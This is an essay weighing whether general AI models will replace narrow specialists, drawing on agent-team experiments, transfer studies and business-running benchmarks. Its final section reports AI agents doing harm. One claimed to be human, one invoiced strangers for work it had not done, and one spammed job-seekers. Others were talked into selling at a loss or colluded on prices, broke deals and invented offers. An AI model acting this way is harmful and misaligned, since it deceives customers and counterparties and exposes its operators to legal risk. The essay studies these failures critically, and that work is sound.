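The costs and benefits of specialisation both change when the workers are machines. Some of the coordination costs that Becker and Murphy describe come from conflicts between workers, who may shirk or hold out for a bigger share. A company that owns all its AI systems could avoid much of that. The benefits of specialisation probably shrink too. People specialise partly because nobody lives long enough to master law, medicine and engineering, and Becker and Murphy thought that specialisation becomes more valuable as knowledge grows. A language model can train on all three fields at once, so there is less need for it to specialise.

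Communication still costs money. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gives a formula for the cost of a debate in which every agent reads what all the others wrote in the previous round. With *K* agents and *T* rounds, the debate uses as much text as

KT + (T − 1) × K(K − 1) × r

separate answers from one agent, where *r* is the share of a single exchange that the agent writes rather than reads. If *r* is one half, five agents debating for two rounds cost as much as 20 separate answers. Ten agents cost as much as 65. Doubling the team more than triples the bill, because the number of messages to read grows with the square of the number of agents.

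A coordinator that passes on only what each agent needs can keep this down, but teams still seem to have an efficient size. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) measured how many tokens (words or parts of words) teams of AI agents used to develop applications. The number of tokens per agent fell as teams grew to about eight agents. Beyond that, both the total and the number per agent rose. Tokens measure cost rather than software quality, so this doesn't establish that eight agents produce the best work.

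### Experiments with teams of agents

Many recent experiments compare a team of AI agents with a single agent. The results are easy to misread because the team usually does more work. If five agents discuss a question and do better than one agent that answered once, the discussion may have helped, or five attempts may just be better than one.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi checked nine published studies to see whether teams of agents outperform a single model. Some comparisons tested teams against both a single answer and a fairer baseline, in which the single model answered several times. Teams beat the single answer in 123 of these, but in 53 of the 123 the advantage disappeared against the fairer baseline. Where the baseline had repeated attempts or a matched budget, teams scored 4.2 percentage points lower on average. In one of the nine studies, by Choi and colleagues, single answers were right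 67.0% of the time, compared with 71.5% for five agents that debated and 74.7% for a majority vote among five separate answers.

In many such experiments every agent sees the same question and the same facts, whereas a company's departments each have private knowledge to share. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi therefore also ran a test called Hidden Profile, which splits the evidence among the agents. Agents that debated did better than a cheaper group that didn't communicate, but worse than agents that received mismatched messages as a placebo, and worse than random guessing among the four options. The test used only one openly available model and one kind of puzzle, but the model was evidently bad at passing relevant facts between agents, a skill the supermarket chain would depend on.

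To control the amount of work, Tran and Kiela gave a single agent and several kinds of team the same limit on reasoning tokens, then asked them questions that require linking several facts. They used four models, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. With a limit of 10,000 tokens, the single agent averaged 42.6%. Teams averaged 38.7% when a planner broke the question into steps and each worker took one, and 39.9% when they solved parts of the question in parallel. Teams whose members all worked on the whole question averaged 42.0% to 42.3%. So the loss seems to come from splitting the question rather than from having several agents.

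Teams did win when the budget was only 100 tokens, but at that level the models hardly reasoned. In a separate test, Tran and Kiela replaced some of the material with random words. The single agent was still ahead when 30% was replaced, but the team that worked in steps did better at 70%. Adding irrelevant sentences narrowed the single agent's lead without reversing it. A team may therefore be useful where information is badly unreliable, though few executives work from documents that corrupted.

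Dividing the work can also help a lot. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested 260 combinations of model, task and team structure, with the same tools, instructions and step limit. On a test of entry-level financial analysis, a single agent succeeded 34.9% of the time and a team under a coordinating agent succeeded 63.1% of the time, a relative improvement of 80.8%. The team could search sources in parallel, while the single agent searched them one at a time and ran out of steps before it had looked widely enough.

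On a planning task in Minecraft, the single agent succeeded 56.8% of the time, and every kind of team did worse, succeeding between 17.0% and 34.6% of the time. To craft a wall, the single agent looked up the recipe, put the materials in place and crafted it. The team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, although the lookup was instant and every agent could already see the inventory. On a test of common business activities, how the agents were organized made little difference, with the best team scoring 66.4% and the single agent 62.9%.

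Coordination added overhead in every case, from 58% over a single agent when agents worked separately to 515% for teams that had both a coordinator and direct contact between members. The limit on steps was the same but actual use differed, so some of the gain in financial analysis may reflect extra work. Kim and colleagues also found that adding agents tended to make results worse once a single agent could solve more than about 45% of a task. If that pattern holds, the case for splitting a given task gets weaker as models improve. The business activities are a small exception.

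The supermarket's decision includes both kinds of work. Agents can collect tax rules, rivals' accounts and population figures in parallel, as they did in the financial test. Weighing those findings against each other is closer to the planning task, because each judgement depends on the ones before it. These experiments suggest that companies will find the research easier to split than the decision, although none of them tested a decision nearly as broad as entering a country.

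The most favourable evidence for specialists comes from *Economy of Minds* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2026), which describes a small market of agents inspired by Hayek's essay on knowledge. Each agent has instructions, a condition for when to act and a fixed bid. When several agents' conditions are met, the highest bidder acts and pays its bid to the agent that acted before it. An agent therefore makes money by leaving the task in a state that others will pay to take over. All agents pay rent. The system replaces bankrupt agents with corrected versions and makes modified copies of rich ones.

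On financial research questions, where each specialist could use only one of four tools, this market improved from 45% to 60% over 30 training tasks. A single agent with all the tools scored 45%. Qi and colleagues then added a generalist with every tool to the market to see whether it would take over. The generalist multiplied briefly around the eleventh and twelfth tasks, then shrank back to a single agent, while the specialists in company filings and web search grew to between five and eight agents each. Qi and colleagues attribute this to the specialists' instructions becoming sharper while the generalist's accumulated broad advice on too many things.

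The results are less consistent in mathematics. The best run scored 57.0%, above the 51.9% reported for a single unrestricted agent, but the average run scored 43.9%. In financial research, the average run beat the single agent, 52.5% to 45.0%.

More importantly, none of these specialists was a narrow system. Within each market, they were all copies of one general language model, which Qi and colleagues never trained further, and they differed only in their instructions and tools. The filings specialist could read a company report because the model's developer had pretrained it on a vast range of text. The experiment is evidence that dividing labour can be worthwhile, but not that a company could do without the underlying general model. The teams tested by Tran and Kiela, and by Kim and colleagues, also ran on general language models.

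This doesn't undermine Drexler's view, since he allowed for components with broad knowledge. It is a bigger problem for anyone who hopes to automate a chief executive's job with systems that are each limited to one field. Such systems would be even worse than these copies at judging what information the others needed, so the losses from splitting the job would probably be larger. The systems might offset those losses by being better or cheaper at their own parts of the job, but these experiments didn't measure that.

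## Whether skills learned on data-rich tasks carry over to data-poor ones

All the agents in those experiments relied on a general model's earlier training, so some transfer clearly takes place. But the incentive argument depends on much more transfer, enough for a system trained on tasks with plenty of data to do jobs with hardly any, such as a chief executive's.

Ben Garfinkel illustrates the basic idea with Shakespearean sonnets. If developers had a trillion of them, he thinks the best way to build a sonnet-writing machine would be to train it on sonnets alone. But Shakespeare published only 154, so developers do better to train a model on English in general and then fine-tune it on the sonnets.

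Skills learned on data-rich tasks can carry over to data-poor ones because the tasks overlap. A model that learns to predict the next word of novels, news reports and recipes has to pick up grammar, vocabulary and a good deal about how people behave. It stores this as internal representations, patterns of numbers that it can reuse on other tasks. Sonnets have the same grammar and much the same vocabulary as other English, so fine-tuning the model to write Shakespearean sonnets only has to teach it the metre, the rhyme scheme and Shakespeare's habits. A large model may need only a few examples in the prompt instead of fine-tuning.

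### How much data pretraining saves

Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, measured the saving at OpenAI. They trained some language models only on code in the programming language Python, and others on English text first and Python afterwards. For each pretrained model, they worked out how much extra Python a model of the same size would have needed to do equally well from scratch. They call this amount the *effective data transferred*. When Python is scarce, it roughly follows the formula

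T = k × F^α × N^β

where T is the effective data transferred, F is the amount of Python in the fine-tuning set (both in characters) and N is the number of parameters. For transfer from English to Python, they estimated k = 19,000, α = 0.18 and β = 0.38.

Take a small model with 40 million parameters and 300,000 characters of Python:

T = 19,000 × 300,000^0.18 × 40,000,000^0.38 ≈ 19,000 × 9.68 × 774 ≈ 142 million

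By Hernandez and colleagues' formula, learning English first helped the model as much as about 142 million characters of Python would have, or 475 times as much Python as it actually had. Their chart shows a ratio closer to 1,000 for this case, so the formula can be off by a factor of two.

With ten times as much Python, T rises by only about half, and the ratio drops from 475 to 72. Pretraining therefore helps most, relative to the data in hand, when data is scarcest. The exponents also imply that making the model ten times larger helps about as much as collecting 100 times more Python. Both results suggest that a developer who can't get more data for a job can partly make up for it with a bigger general model, which supports the incentive argument.

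The experiments also support Garfinkel's guess about the trillion sonnets. When Python was plentiful, the smallest models did better without pretraining. Hernandez and colleagues call this "ossification", meaning that pretraining can leave a model less able to adapt, though they warn that large models might behave differently. They also tried replacing half of the English with code in other programming languages. By their estimate, this raised the value of pretraining only about tenfold for a large model that had seen almost no Python. They concluded that training directly on the target is much better where possible.

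Google researchers reported a similar effect in translation in 2020. Training one system on many languages improved its translations from languages with little text, because it could use what it had learned from the others.

Both results date from the early years of large language models, and Hernandez and colleagues had tested only one target. Barnett (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer*, tried five, fine-tuning a model with 2.8 billion parameters at 15 stages of its pretraining. He used the formula

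L = (A × p^−a + G) × f^−b + E

where L is the model's prediction error, p is the amount of pretraining and f is the amount of fine-tuning data. E is the error that no amount of training can remove. The important term is G, the *transfer gap*. As pretraining grows without limit, A × p^−a shrinks to nothing but G remains, and only more data on the task itself can reduce its effect.

G varied widely. It was 0.17 for mathematics papers and 2.57 for biographies of people in an invented universe. If f is 1,000, which is within the range Barnett tested, unlimited pretraining would still leave an avoidable error of 0.11 on the mathematics papers and 1.10 on the biographies. G was 0.60 for emails from Enron, the bankrupt energy company, but that result is less encouraging than it may look because the model had already seen those emails in pretraining.

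A small gap doesn't always mean that skills carry over. The gap was smaller for a house cat's genome than for the Enron emails, probably because most of the genome is unpredictable and left little for any model to learn.

Later work has confirmed that pretraining can replace a lot of scarce data. *Scaling Laws for Data-Efficient Visual Transfer Learning* (2025) reports the same for images, where the amount of pretraining data affected performance most and the amount of fine-tuning data had a fairly modest effect. But how much pretraining helps depends heavily on the task. These studies measured how well models predict text or handle images, which is very different from how well they manage an operation.

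### When earlier training hurts

Training on one task can also make a model worse at another. Researchers call this *negative transfer* when earlier training gets in the way of a new task, and *forgetting* when new training damages an old skill. *Is There a Sound Argument for Generality in AI?* raises both as reasons to doubt that one general model will be cheaper than many narrow ones.

Fine-tuning a model on one kind of task can make it much worse at others. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter model on worked solutions to mathematics problems. Its average score in mathematics rose from 27.7% to 49.8%, but its average on tests of conversation, common sense, following instructions and spotting false statements fell from 45.7% to 21.1%. Conversely, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to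 Reward?*, fine-tuned a smaller model on 5,000 conversations, and its score on a standard mathematics test fell from 71.6% to 46.2%.

A company that fine-tunes a general model for one job may end up with a narrow model. This matters little if the company keeps a copy of the original, but it is a problem for a developer that wants a single model to keep learning new jobs.

The same essay appeals to the no-free-lunch theorem, which it takes to mean that no single model can be best in every possible domain. David Wolpert proved in the 1990s that if every logically possible problem counts equally, all learning methods are equally accurate, on average, on cases they haven't seen.

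Suppose a shop was busy on each of the last four Saturdays. The fifth Saturday is busy in half of all the possible histories that begin this way and quiet in the other half. A rule that predicts another busy Saturday is right in half of these histories, and so is a rule that predicts a quiet one.

The no-free-lunch theorem implies that no learning method can be good in every conceivable world. But in the real world, a shop that was busy four Saturdays in a row is usually busy on the fifth, and customers don't ask developers to solve a random sample of all conceivable problems. Real jobs have language, arithmetic and human motives in common, which is why pretraining helps at all. The theorem also applies to the methods that produce narrow systems, so it gives them no advantage. A general model may still lose to a specialist at particular tasks, depending on factors such as its size and training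 data, and only a direct comparison can show which is better.

### Practice with checkable answers

After pretraining, developers now use a great deal of reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. In mathematics, the program compares the model's answer with the correct one, and in coding it runs automated tests. These tasks are about as rich in data as tasks can be, so they are a good place to look for the transfer to data-poor tasks that the incentive argument depends on.

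Several groups have trained models on mathematics in this way and then tested them on other tasks. Huan and colleagues gave their 14-billion-parameter model mathematics problems and rewarded correct answers instead of showing it solutions. *Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) trained models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters on 40,000 problems. Yin and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 5,000 competition problems, and separately on 5,000 open-ended chat prompts. A second model that had learned from human preferences scored the answers to the chat prompts.

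| Study and model size | Training | Test | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huan and colleagues, 14 billion | Mathematics | Mathematics | +26.1 |
| | Mathematics | Science, coding, planning and medicine | +20.8 |
| | Mathematics | Conversation, common sense, instructions and false statements | +7.5 |
| Hu and colleagues, 1.5 billion | Mathematics | Mathematics | +3.1 |
| | Mathematics | Coding, law, finance, medicine and fact-checking | −1.8 |
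| Hu and colleagues, 3 billion | Mathematics | Mathematics | +6.5 |
| | Mathematics | Coding, law, finance, medicine and fact-checking | +1.4 |
| Yin and colleagues, 4 billion | Mathematics | Mathematics | +8.2 |
| | Mathematics | Coding | +24.4 |
| | Mathematics | Open-ended chat | +25.6 |
| | Chat | Mathematics | +7.6 |
| | Chat | Open-ended chat | +56.9 |

The gain of 20.8 points is less impressive than it looks because about two thirds of it comes from one planning test, where the score rose from 10.7% to 65.4%. The original model may have been failing that test partly for superficial reasons, such as giving answers in the wrong format. On the medical questions, the score rose only from 37.6% to 40.2%. (The table uses the mean of the four scores Huan and colleagues report, because the average they print is higher and doesn't match those scores.)

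Hu and colleagues' results are much worse, possibly because their smallest model had already learned from the output of DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model. It may have had little general skill left to gain from more mathematics. The 3-billion-parameter model, which came from a different family, improved slightly on the other tests.

They also compared 18 existing models with their versions from before reinforcement learning. On average, the models improved by 2.9 points in the fields they had practised and got 3.2 points worse elsewhere. But eight of the 18 got worse even in their own fields, so some of the decline elsewhere is probably due to bad training rather than failed transfer. The comparison is more useful when limited to the models that had practised mathematics, code or both. These gained 11.1 points in mathematics and 5.8 in coding, but lost 0.3 on questions that depend on specialist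 knowledge, such as law, finance and medicine.

Skills did transfer in the opposite direction. A model trained on varied questions outside mathematics and coding got better at mathematics, although it got worse at law, finance and medicine. Hu and colleagues suggest that less structured reasoning includes most of what structured reasoning requires. If so, this weakens the incentive argument, which needs skills to carry over from structured tasks to less structured ones.

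Other studies are more encouraging. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) compares four fields and finds that mathematics was the most useful to practise, while general reasoning benefited from practice in any of the others. The comparison uses guaranteed minimum scores rather than measured ones. In *REASONING GYM* (2025), a model that practised games improved at algebra by 21.8%, even though it remained poor at the games. In *Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Integrated Interleaved Thinking towards Cross-Domain Generalization* (2025), a model learned to use a code tool on mathematics problems and then did better on questions about business, philosophy and biology. It seems to have learned when to use a tool, which is useful in any subject.

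Yin and colleagues came closest to testing work that is hard to score. Practice in mathematics transferred substantially, raising their model's win rate in open-ended chat from 4.3% to 29.9%. Practice on chat itself raised it to 61.2%, a gain about twice as large. More practice on questions with checkable answers doesn't seem to close the gap, since a model trained on 46 times as many questions from many subjects reached only 30.3%.

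Even open-ended chat is an easy case, because another model can judge an answer in seconds. None of these experiments included a decision whose results take years to appear. They suggest that skills carry over best between tasks that need similar reasoning, but they don't show whether mathematics and deciding whether to buy a rival company are similar enough in that respect.

Developers can also try to avoid the need for transfer by making messy work easier to score. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) extends reinforcement learning to fields without simple right answers by having a model mark each response against a list of criteria. In medicine, the HealthBench test has about 48,000 criteria written by clinicians. A model could use a similar rubric to check whether a business plan for entering a new country considers exchange rates and planning law, but not whether the plan would make money. A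 model trained this way could therefore learn to write plans that experts admire without learning to make good decisions.

### Why developers buy practice for particular jobs

Developers increasingly buy *training environments*, simulated tasks with automatic scores. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people in this trade for Epoch AI, a research organisation. One environment might be a copy of Excel in which the model builds a table of revenue by region, and another might be an imitation Bloomberg terminal in which it looks up companies' growth rates. Most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000 each, and a good copy of a complex product such as Slack can cost about $300,000. The news site The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year. Mathematics and coding came first, but Barber and Denain found rapid growth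 in office work such as filing expense reports and updating customer records.

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel argues that these purchases show how little developers expect from generalisation. People don't rehearse every program they might need at work, so buying such practice for models is a waste of money if they will soon learn on the job as people do. If they won't, he argues, they are not close to replacing human workers.

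Patel gives the example of a biologist who has to decide whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or just looks like one. An AI researcher told her that it would be easy to train a model for that. Patel objects that a job contains hundreds of such tasks, which vary between laboratories and from day to day, and nobody will build a training programme for each. He thinks human workers are valuable precisely because they don't need a separate training programme for every task.

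Patel considers the reply that teaching a skill once, in training, is cheaper than having every copy of a model learn it separately for each customer. He accepts this for common tools such as web browsers, but thinks people underestimate how much of a job is specific to one company.

The reply seems stronger than Patel allows, at least as an objection to inferring weak transfer from what developers buy. A hospital sends surgeons on a course before they use a new machine, even though they could probably work it out themselves, because mistakes are expensive and the course is cheap. A developer with millions of customers who use spreadsheets would likewise have reason to pay for spreadsheet practice even if its model learned quickly. The purchases show that practice is worth its price, but not how badly the model would do without it. The reply does not answer Patel's point about skills specific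 to one company, since no developer can sell the same practice in those skills to everyone.

Patel put his argument to Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, in a 2026 episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast. Amodei agreed that there was a puzzle but guessed that it didn't matter, and called it a "red herring" to treat reinforcement learning as different from pretraining in this respect. The comparison suggests a different explanation for the purchases. Developers pretrain on cookery, law and football because breadth makes the model adaptable, and nobody takes this as evidence that learning from text doesn't transfer. Practice in hundreds of environments could make a model adaptable in the same way.

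*Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* is a 2025 conversation between Ajeya Cotra, then an adviser at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, and Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton. Cotra suggested that training an AI on 10 million attempts at various video games might reduce the number of real-world examples it needs to learn a lawyer's or an engineer's work from 10 million to 10,000. She thought companies were trying this and could succeed. Narayanan agreed that some executives had stated it as their strategy.

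Even a thousandfold reduction in the examples needed might not be enough for a system to learn a chief executive's job. If each example is 15 minutes of work, 500 executives could supply 10,000 examples in five hours. If each example is a major decision with a known result, and each executive's company makes two a year, supplying 10,000 would take ten years, plus the time until the last results are known.

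The people Barber and Denain interviewed gave some support to both sides. One founder of an environment company said that mathematics tasks are easy to make but the skills they teach don't transfer as well to other abilities, which would help explain the move into office work. A researcher at a smaller AI developer wanted tasks that draw on common skills instead of unrelated skills, which suggests the researcher expected training on one task to help with others.

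### One model trained job by job

Suppose a developer trains a single model in accounting, then customer service, then logistics, until it can do a thousand jobs. The model is general by most definitions, but its training could fit either of Ngo's approaches.

The task-based and generalisation-based approaches differ in how much practice each new job takes. If the thousandth job needs as much as the first, the developer is following the task-based approach and just storing the results in one model. If the first job takes 100,000 practice tasks and the thousandth takes 100, most of the skill comes from earlier jobs, and the approach is largely generalisation-based. A developer could start with the task-based approach and gradually move towards the generalisation-based one without changing its methods.

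A customer may not care whether a system is general or narrow if developers can simulate the job it will do. The difference matters a great deal for a chief executive's job, because large companies are so hard to simulate that the system would have to rely on skills learned from other tasks.

### What would settle the dispute

Narayanan expects AI systems to learn most real-world work inside real organisations, which would limit how fast they can improve. He told Cotra that he would count it against his view if skills from games carried over substantially to open-ended tasks, or if somebody built convincing simulations. He said the most persuasive experiment would be to develop a real-world ability entirely or mostly in a laboratory, and suggested driving, planning a wedding, or talking to a client and then drafting an effective legal complaint.

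He would also have been impressed by a general personal assistant that worked well enough in 2025 or 2026 for people to want to use it for tasks like email and booking flights. He didn't mind if early versions were too slow and expensive to sell, because he expected costs to fall quickly. He cared more about reliability, especially for tools like shopping agents, whose mistakes spend the customer's money, whereas a poor report from a research tool wastes the reader's time.

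Cotra agreed that transfer was a good test of their disagreement, but thought it would be hard to measure. Researchers can't tell whether a model has carried a skill over to a new task unless they know it wasn't trained on that task, and developers don't publish what they train on. Narayanan suggested giving a model a phrasebook for a language it had never seen. Cotra knew of a similar experiment but found it unsatisfying because the model never had to become fluent.

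Narayanan tested each new model by playing rock-paper-scissors with it and letting it go first. He won every time, and when he asked one model why he was so good at the game, it suggested that he must be reading its mind. A later model noticed that he was choosing his moves to beat it, but it was still confused about taking turns. He assumed OpenAI had taught its models about such situations through fine-tuning. Cotra wondered whether better reasoning could make up for a poor grasp of context, but neither of them could check without the training data.

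## How general models perform when given a business to run

Nobody has yet put an AI system in charge of a large company. In the closest tests, a language model runs a small business, simulated or real, with some money and an instruction to make more.

### Simulated companies

Few of these tests include human players. In one exception, from 2024, Hamza Mudassir, Kamal Munir and colleagues at the University of Cambridge had 344 students and senior bank executives run a simulated car company, and gave OpenAI's GPT-4o the same task. GPT-4o beat the best human players on most measures, including profit and market share, according to *AI Can (Mostly) Outperform Human CEOs*. But a simulated board dismissed it sooner than the best students, because it coped badly with sudden shocks such as the fall in demand during the Covid-19 pandemic. GPT-4o is long out of date, and later simulations are harder.

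*Vending-Bench* (2025), by Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson, founders of the testing company Andon Labs, gave models a much simpler business to run, a single simulated vending machine. Claude 3.5 Sonnet managed the machine well in its best run. In its worst, it failed to stock the machine, looked for a support team that didn't exist and announced that the business had closed. When the simulation kept charging for the machine, it complained about "unauthorized fees".

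Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* gives each model $500 to run a simulated vending machine business for a year. The model finds suppliers online, orders by email, stocks the machine and sets prices. Some suppliers try to cheat it, deliveries arrive late and customers demand refunds. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had the highest average balance over five runs, $15,515, followed by Claude Opus 5 with $11,182. The best score has risen by about $822 a month. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000, four times GPT-6 Astra's balance, though that figure doesn't come from an actual run.

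Chen, Narasimhan and Liu's *CEO-Bench* (2026) tests agents on something closer to an executive's job. An agent runs a fictional software company for 500 days, starting with $1 million and no customers. It sets prices, buys advertising, funds research, posts on social media and negotiates with large customers. It can't see how satisfied customers are or how much they would pay, so it has to work this out from sales records, cancellations and complaints. Over the 500 days, customers' tastes gradually change, competitors improve and the economy goes through booms and slumps.

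They tested 16 models, with three runs each. Only three models finished even their best run with more money than they started with.

| System | Cash after its best run | Runs that went bankrupt |
|---|---|---|
| Simple rule, no language model | $15.8 million | – |
| Claude Fable 5 | $12.6 million | 1 of 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $11.3 million | 2 of 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $2.4 million | 1 of 3 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | $0.4 million | 0 of 3 |
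| Grok 4.20 | Bankrupt on day 59 | 3 of 3 |

Ranking models by their best run overstates how well erratic models perform. GPT-5.6 Sol ranked near the top on its best run but went bankrupt around day 190 in the other two.

The rule that beat all the models fixes its prices, concentrates advertising and development on a few groups of customers, and adjusts computing capacity to recent use. Chen and colleagues chose its settings by trying many combinations in the simulator, an advantage the models didn't have. The rule still made only a small fraction of the $2.2 billion they roughly estimate is possible.

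Simple rules also did well in *AutoVend* (2026), where an agent manages a network of vending machines that share a warehouse and every restocking visit costs money. Four of the five agents did worse than a standard rule for controlling stock.

These rules are crude narrow systems. The incentive argument applies only to jobs with too little data to train a system on directly, so the rules' success doesn't count against it.

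*Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (2026) puts a model in charge of a simulated company's finances for 132 months. Across 11 models, only 16% of runs survived to the end, and larger models were not reliably better. In Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues' *CoffeeBench* (2026), six agents play the farmers, roasters and retailers in a simulated coffee supply chain for 90 days. Claude Sonnet 5.5 earned the most, with GPT-6 Astra close behind. Because the agents trade with each other, these results rank the models but don't show whether any of them is good at business.

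### Real shops and start-ups

In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude 3.7 Sonnet run a small self-service shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The first trial lasted a month, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude ran a store and lost money by selling below cost*. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that the model lost money, claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer, and let employees talk it into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss.

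For the second phase, Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 4 and then 4.5, gave the agent software to track customers, and added machines in New York and London. Anthropic's charts show that loss-making weeks became rare as the phase went on. Because both the models and the tools changed, nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from each. The Decoder noted that the agent still made legal errors and that people could still manipulate it.

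Journalists at the *Wall Street Journal* demonstrated the second problem in December 2025. One agent ran a kiosk in their newsroom and another acted as its chief executive. According to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*, the business started with $1,000 and went broke buying things that included a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish. Reporters also persuaded the agent to give away its entire stock. Adding an AI supervisor evidently didn't protect the business, perhaps because the supervisor was the same kind of system as the agent and had the same weaknesses.

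In April 2026, Andon Labs opened a San Francisco boutique managed by an AI agent called Luna, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. SFist's *New Boutique in SF's Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026) reports that Luna had a budget of $100,000 and chose the stock, decoration and two employees. People at Andon Labs signed the lease and helped with permits. Luna failed to schedule anyone for opening day, then persuaded an employee to come in at the last minute.

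The shop had lost about $13,000 by the time Bloomberg visited, according to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, and Luna calculated that it needed to take in about $500 a day to break even. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) reports that a visitor from the local news site SFGATE found no customers there in September. Luna's decisions don't account for all of the loss, since Andon Labs agreed to a rent of $7,500 a month, or about $250 a day, which is half of what the shop needs to break even. Andon Labs' founders never expected the shop to make much money.

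A café in Stockholm run by an AI agent called Mona began better. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) describes its first two weeks, which is too short a period to tell whether customers came for the coffee or the novelty.

Two other trials let models choose their own business. One, Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), gave seven leading models a computer and $300 each for 72 hours. None earned anything. Qwen 3.8 invoiced strangers for more than $12,000 of work it hadn't done, and Bottleneck Labs immediately cancelled the invoices. Grok 4.5 collected the email addresses of about 780 job-seekers and sent them spam. Muse chose to do nothing for over 40 hours.

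Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* tested 15 businesses run by AI models, including a site selling same-day funeral programmes. Each had $1,000 and 77 hours, according to SnipVote's *Make Me a Million-Bench* (2026). All 15 lost money. The five that ran on an OpenAI model lost the least, $89 on average, but sold nothing. The five that ran on an Anthropic model made 11 of the 12 sales and lost $203 on average. Few human founders would make a profit in three days either, and neither trial included human founders for comparison.

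### Why the models fail

An agent running a business might fail because it doesn't know enough about the world, because it loses track of what it is doing over a long period, or because people talk it into bad deals. Only the first bears directly on the argument that economic incentives favor general systems. If a shop fails because the agent managing it doesn't know about permits, broader training would help, but a narrow system can lose track of its work as easily as a general one.

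Some of the failures came from missing knowledge. Luna struggled with permits and other legal matters, and ordered too many kinds of scented candle. But a large language model has already read a great deal about permits and shops, so more reading may not help. With the candles, Luna probably lacked local knowledge, such as how many people walk past that shop and what they would buy there. This is the kind of knowledge Hayek had in mind, and pretraining doesn't supply it. A manager has to learn it by trying things and watching customers.

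*CEO-Bench* tests this ability directly, because its customers are invented and so can't appear in any model's training data. The agents had to find out which advertising channel worked best for each group of customers. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 spent a larger share on the best channel than random choice would have, while Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.20 spent a smaller share. The better models also forecast their cash four weeks ahead more accurately. Learning from messy evidence therefore seems to matter at least as much as prior knowledge. Because such learning is a general skill, these results give the incentive argument some indirect support.

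*Loss of coherence* is easier to recognise. In August, Luna dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but only after someone reminded it of a policy it had written itself (Stan, 2026, *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*). In the original *Vending-Bench*, breakdowns had no clear connection with when the model ran out of room for earlier messages, so a full memory doesn't fully explain such lapses.

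METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, estimates how long a task can be before a model has only a 50% chance of completing it. This *50% time horizon* is measured by how long the task takes a skilled person, and most of the tasks involve software. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put it at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5, though a correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. By May 2026, METR estimated at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that METR's current tasks can't reliably measure anything above 16 hours.

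Sixteen hours is two working days, and a chief executive's decisions can take years to play out. It would be a mistake, though, to treat the time horizon as the longest period for which a model can run a business. Suppose a model has a 16-hour horizon and is equally likely to fail in every hour. Its chance of completing *t* hours of work is then

0.5^(t ÷ 16)

A simulated year on Vending-Bench 2 takes at least 3,000 messages. At two minutes per message, a person would need 100 hours, and the model would have about a 1% chance of finishing a task that long. Yet Andon Labs reports that the best models work at a steady rate all year with no sign of getting worse. This is probably because a business can survive most mistakes. A shop that orders too many crisps can order fewer next week, whereas one serious bug may make a program fail its test. Much of the work also repeats, so an agent with good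 notes doesn't have to remember everything.

Chen and colleagues shortened their simulation from 500 days to 50. If coherence over long periods were the main problem, the models should have done much better, but none finished above its starting balance. This isn't conclusive, because a new company has to spend money on customers before they pay it back, and 50 days may be too short to recover that spending. But it suggests that these models have trouble coordinating a company's decisions even over a few weeks.

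Bad deals caused the most memorable losses, including those on the tungsten cubes and the newsroom's fish. GPT-5.1 once paid a supplier that had gone out of business, and bought cans of soda for $2.40 each. The Decoder suggests that agents tend to be too friendly without strict guidelines. That is probably a side effect of training them to help whoever is talking to them, and it is partly a drawback of generality. Nobody can talk a program that only sets prices into a bad deal, but a company using one would still need someone to negotiate with suppliers.

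Newer models are harder to exploit, though progress is uneven. Claude Opus 4.8 did worse on Vending-Bench 2 than its predecessor, Opus 4.7, partly because it dealt badly with agents trying to take advantage of it. More recently, models have begun to exploit others. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a simulation in which three models run rival machines and email each other under pseudonyms. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price for drinks. According to Inc. Russia, the minimum was $2.15, and as soon as the others agreed, GPT-5.6 Sol began selling at $2.14. Claude Opus 5 broke 11 agreements over six runs and invented cheaper offers to push down its suppliers' prices. A real company that fixed prices could face prosecution, so a model that avoids bad deals in this way may still be unsuitable for running a business.

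A developer could test the three explanations separately by removing one difficulty at a time. One version of a trial would give the agent a briefing on local law, prices and customers. A second would restart it every week with complete and accurate notes. In a third, suppliers and customers would accept only fixed prices, so the agent couldn't bargain. The change that raised profits most would point to the main cause.

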